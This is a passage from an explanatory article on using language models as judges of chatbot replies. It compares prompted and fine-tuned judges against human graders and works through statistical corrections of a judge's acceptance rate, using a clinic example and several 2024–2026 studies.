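| Second expert | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
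| Trained classifiers | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o | 1.40 | 2.43 | 0.18 | 1.38 | 2.78 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.66 | 2.96 | 0.09 | 1.42 | 2.61 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 1.61 | 0.09 | 3.86 | 4.06 | 2.18 |

The GPT models did very well on complete answers and poorly on middling ones. The way error is measured doesn't produce this pattern. If a judge missed ideas at one fixed rate and wrongly credited them at another, its error would change in a straight line from the worst answers to the best. On the anaemia question, GPT-5.2's error was 0.71 for the worst answers and 0 for the best, so its error for answers with six ideas would be about 0.3, but it was actually 2.61.

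The trained classifiers had far more labels than the prompted models, so the study can't separate the benefit of changing the weights from the benefit of seeing more graded answers. The same expert graded both the training and test answers, but the second expert agreed with her so closely that her grading habits can't have affected the results much. The prompts were originally written for GPT-4o, which may partly explain why Claude did so badly on anaemia, where it credited an average of 5.57 ideas to answers that contained none.

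Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest letting the model score the clearly good and clearly bad answers and sending the middling ones to a person. But they grouped the model's errors by the expert's score, and in practice only the model's score is available for sorting answers. If the clinic's judge mistakenly gives full marks to "See a doctor today if she gets worse", no nurse will see that reply.

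An earlier study of essays found an even larger advantage for training. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, used 12,978 school essays on eight topics and trained on 80% of them. The average weighted kappas were:

| Scorer | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with rubric | 0.344 |
| GPT-4 with rubric and graded examples | 0.474 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.662 |
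| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.738 |
| R²BERT, an older trained scorer | 0.794 |

The results behind these averages varied widely by topic. With examples, GPT-4 reached 0.784 on one topic, slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama's 0.771, but only 0.257 on another. The topics had different score ranges and rubrics, and a prompted judge has to work out from a few examples how the graders used each range. On a second set of essays, by Chinese pupils, the gap was much smaller, with 0.673 for GPT-4 and 0.754 for the fine-tuned Llama.

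### Comparisons with current models

GPT-4 is old, and the best current models can sometimes match human graders without any training. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people graded each student's exam, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. Gemini 3 Flash, given the reference solution and a detailed marking scheme, differed from the graders' average by 1.64.

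An average of two graders is an easier target than a single grader, so Habibullah and colleagues also calculated, for each student,

d = ½(|A − G₁| + |A − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|

where A is the judge's total and G₁ and G₂ are the graders' totals. A negative average means that the judge disagrees with the graders less than they disagree with each other. It was −0.54 for Gemini 3 Flash and close to zero for GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus 5 did worse than a human grader (+1.13).

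Small open models did need training. The researchers fine-tuned five of them, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on about 3,900 graded answers from this exam and one in machine learning. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On students held out from training, the average error fell from 5.54 to 1.87 points on the vision exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the machine learning exam, which has about 65 points. All five models then did at least as well as a human grader on both exams. Training on only one exam also reduced the error on the other, to 3.57 points for vision and 5.36 for machine learning, so part of what the models learned was general grading skill.

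These results look much better for prompting than the biology study's, partly because the two studies count errors differently. An exam total can be right even if the judge gives two points too many on one question and two too few on another, while the biology study counts every wrong mark. The exam prompts also contained far more of the grading standard.

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested Jev, a model that answers fixed-choice questions with a probability for each option, on 46 test sets from published language research. With a prompt alone, it matched or beat the published method on all eight sets where that method had not been trained on the task's own labels, but on only four of the other 38. Most of the tasks involve classifying texts rather than grading a model's output, and the researchers deliberately included hard ones.

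The most common reason they found for a shortfall was that annotators followed a convention that wasn't clear from the label's name. In one dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. They applied it to 150 test posts, while Jev, using the label's literal meaning, applied it to 85.

Stating such conventions in the prompt raised scores by only 2.5 points, while a full search using labels raised them by 14.4. The search rewrites the questions, sometimes adds graded examples, and fits a small statistical model that turns Jev's answers into a final label. It therefore uses human labels both inside and outside the prompt without changing Jev's weights.

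Šuppa and Kopčan compared this search with fine-tuning on 13 tasks where the prompt had fallen short. Each method had 500 training labels, and the table gives the median share of the gap to the published method that it closed:

| Method | Gap closed | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities | 23% | $0.04 |
| Searching for better questions | 72% | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuning a small classifier | 59% | 0.37 GPU-hours |
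| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 97% | 1.03 GPU-hours |

The search and the fine-tuning also used another 376 to 1,000 labels to choose between versions, so the clinic would need closer to 1,000 graded replies than 500. Three of the 13 tasks score the same English learners' essays, but leaving them out changes the figures by no more than six points.

Training can also correct a judge's overuse of a few grades, a fault that accuracy doesn't show. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), a study of critical-thinking essays, Llama 3.1 8B had similar accuracy with and without fine-tuning, but the untrained version gave nearly all essays the few most common grades. Its F1 score and Krippendorff's alpha were much lower as a result. The best fine-tuned version performed about as well as a prompted GPT-5-mini.

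### What a trained judge can lose

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of judgement can make it worse at others. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four open models already fine-tuned as judges. One of them, Prometheus, scores single answers. On its own test set, it reached a correlation of 0.864, against 0.742 for GPT-4. On another judge's test set, where it had to choose between two answers, its accuracy was 24.6%, or 54.2% if it scored the two separately, against 84.2% for GPT-4.

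The trained judges also tended to choose polished wrong answers. On four sets of pairs built to test this, they picked the right answer 17% to 47% of the time, worse than guessing, while GPT-4 picked it 64% to 77% of the time. Changing the trained judges' prompts helped little. When Huang and colleagues told two of them to reason before the verdict, both kept to the output format they had learned.

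This is weak evidence against training on human verdicts, because three of the four judges were trained on verdicts from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and some of the tests used those models' labels as the correct answers. The judges were also small models from 2023. But a narrow training set could cause the same problems even if people had labelled it.

A trained judge's insensitivity to its prompt can be useful. Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble telling the judge to be harsh and never to give partial credit for work that doesn't run, which contradicted the marking scheme. The average error of one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, rose from 4.06 to 23.81 points. After fine-tuning on the grades from both exams, no model's error rose by more than 0.32 points under this or two other harsh preambles. The same stability could be a problem for the clinic. A prompted judge can apply the head nurse's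 new rule about late messages at once, but a judge trained on the old verdicts may not apply the rule until the clinic retrains it.

Replacing the chatbot can also make a trained judge out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to hard maths problems. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Some of that drop may occur because stronger models make subtler mistakes. In a cleaner comparison, which tested all the judges on the same newer answers, those trained on newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than those trained on older ones. Accuracy also fell on questions that were not in the training set.

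### Correcting an average

If the clinic only wants to know what share of its chatbot's replies are acceptable, it can keep an imperfect judge and correct the total. The judge grades a large number N of replies, and nurses grade a separate random sample of n replies that the judge also grades. The corrected estimate is

μ̂ = (judge's mean on the N replies) + (mean of human minus judge on the n replies)

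Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 replies. The nurses and the judge both label another 200, and the judge accepts 30 that the nurses reject and rejects 10 that they accept. Subtracting the judge's acceptance rate from the nurses' on those 200 gives (10 − 30)/200 = −0.10, so the corrected share for the 10,000 is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

The variance of the estimate has two parts:

Var(μ̂) = Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/n

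J is the judge's verdict and H is the nurses' verdict, each 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Var(J) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and dividing by 10,000 makes it negligible. Var(H − J) is 40/200 − 0.10² = 0.19, and dividing by 200 gives 0.00095. The standard error is about 0.031, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.76. Grading another million replies with the judge would hardly narrow the interval.

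The nurses' 200 grades alone would have given a standard error of 0.032, so 10,000 judge verdicts have added almost nothing. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a better version that gives the judge a weight λ. It can be written as

μ̂ = H̄ₙ + λ(J̄_N − J̄ₙ)

where the bars are means over the N or n replies. This starts from the nurses' average and adjusts it if the judge's verdicts suggest that their sample was easier or harder than the rest. With the best weight, about 0.55 here, the standard error falls to 0.028, as if the nurses had graded about 262 replies instead of 200.

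The correction uses only the judge's average error, so it can fix the total but not individual verdicts. At the rates in the sample, the judge has wrongly accepted about 1,500 of the 10,000 replies and wrongly rejected about 500. The average error of −0.10 doesn't show which replies these are, so the one that tells the mother to wait two days still passes.

The sample must also be random and come from the chatbot whose replies the clinic is measuring. If the nurses grade only replies that worried someone, the difference will be wrong for the rest. A correction for last year's chatbot may also be wrong for this year's, because a judge's bias can change with the quality of the replies it grades.

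Dorner and colleagues show how badly this can distort a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 10 more. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, every extra correct answer counts as a mistake, so A scores 95 and B, the better model, scores 90.

### How many human labels a judge can save

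Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased correction of this kind can make n human labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true score. A judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can therefore save at most half the human labels, however many outputs it grades.

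Suppose, for example, that the chatbot fails on 10% of replies, and the judge catches every failure but also rejects an equal number of good replies. The judge agrees with the nurses on 90% of replies, but only half of its rejections are right. ρ² is then 0.44, so correcting the judge's total with 200 labels gives an estimate at most as precise as 360 labels would give alone.

The proof assumes yes/no scores, a uniformly random labelled sample and an unbiased estimate, and it does not use differences between kinds of question. The condition compares how often the chatbot is right with how often the judge agrees with the nurses, so it can hold even when the judge is a much stronger model than the chatbot. For example, the limit applies if the chatbot is right 97% of the time and the judge agrees with the nurses on 95% of replies.

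High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, a judge that rejects one reply in ten at random will agree with the nurses on 82% of replies and get the total right on average. But its verdicts give no information about which replies are right, so the nurses need as many labels as before.

In tests on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, the possible saving sometimes came close to half the labels but never reached half. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it was often much smaller. With yes/no verdicts, it exceeded half only when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving somewhat.

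The clinic can do better if judging is easier than answering, as it may be when the judge has the fever rule and the appointment record. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the chatbot, each human label can be worth up to 2/ε labels. If the chatbot fails on 10% of replies and the judge errs on 2%, each label could in principle be worth up to ten.

### Modelling the judge's two error rates

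A correction can also treat wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Let t be the share of bad replies that the judge rejects, f the share of good replies that it wrongly rejects, and φ the chatbot's true failure rate. The judge's overall rejection rate is then

r = f + (t − f)φ, so φ = (r − f) / (t − f)

In the clinic's sample of 200, the judge rejected 30 of the 60 bad replies and 10 of the 140 good ones, so t is 0.50 and f is 0.071. With r at 0.20, the failure rate φ is 0.30, which matches the corrected acceptance rate of 0.70. But t is estimated from only 60 replies, and if its true value were 0.40, φ would be 0.39.

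Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to limit the effect of such uncertainty. Their method finds the values of φ, t and f that best fit all the verdicts together, while keeping t and f within ranges set by the labelled sample. By default, each range covers the middle 75% of plausible values, which for the clinic's t would be about 0.43 to 0.57. More labels narrow the ranges.

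These limits bias the estimate somewhat if the true rate lies outside its range, but they make the estimate vary less from sample to sample. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. When they grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated the rates within each group, the error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce.

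The proof by Dorner and colleagues doesn't cover this method, because it accepts some bias, but the reported gains are still modest. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels, or 286 graded replies instead of 200. The method also assumes the nurses' labels are correct. If either verdict is reasonable for many of the replies, the clinic has to decide how to count those replies before it applies the correction.
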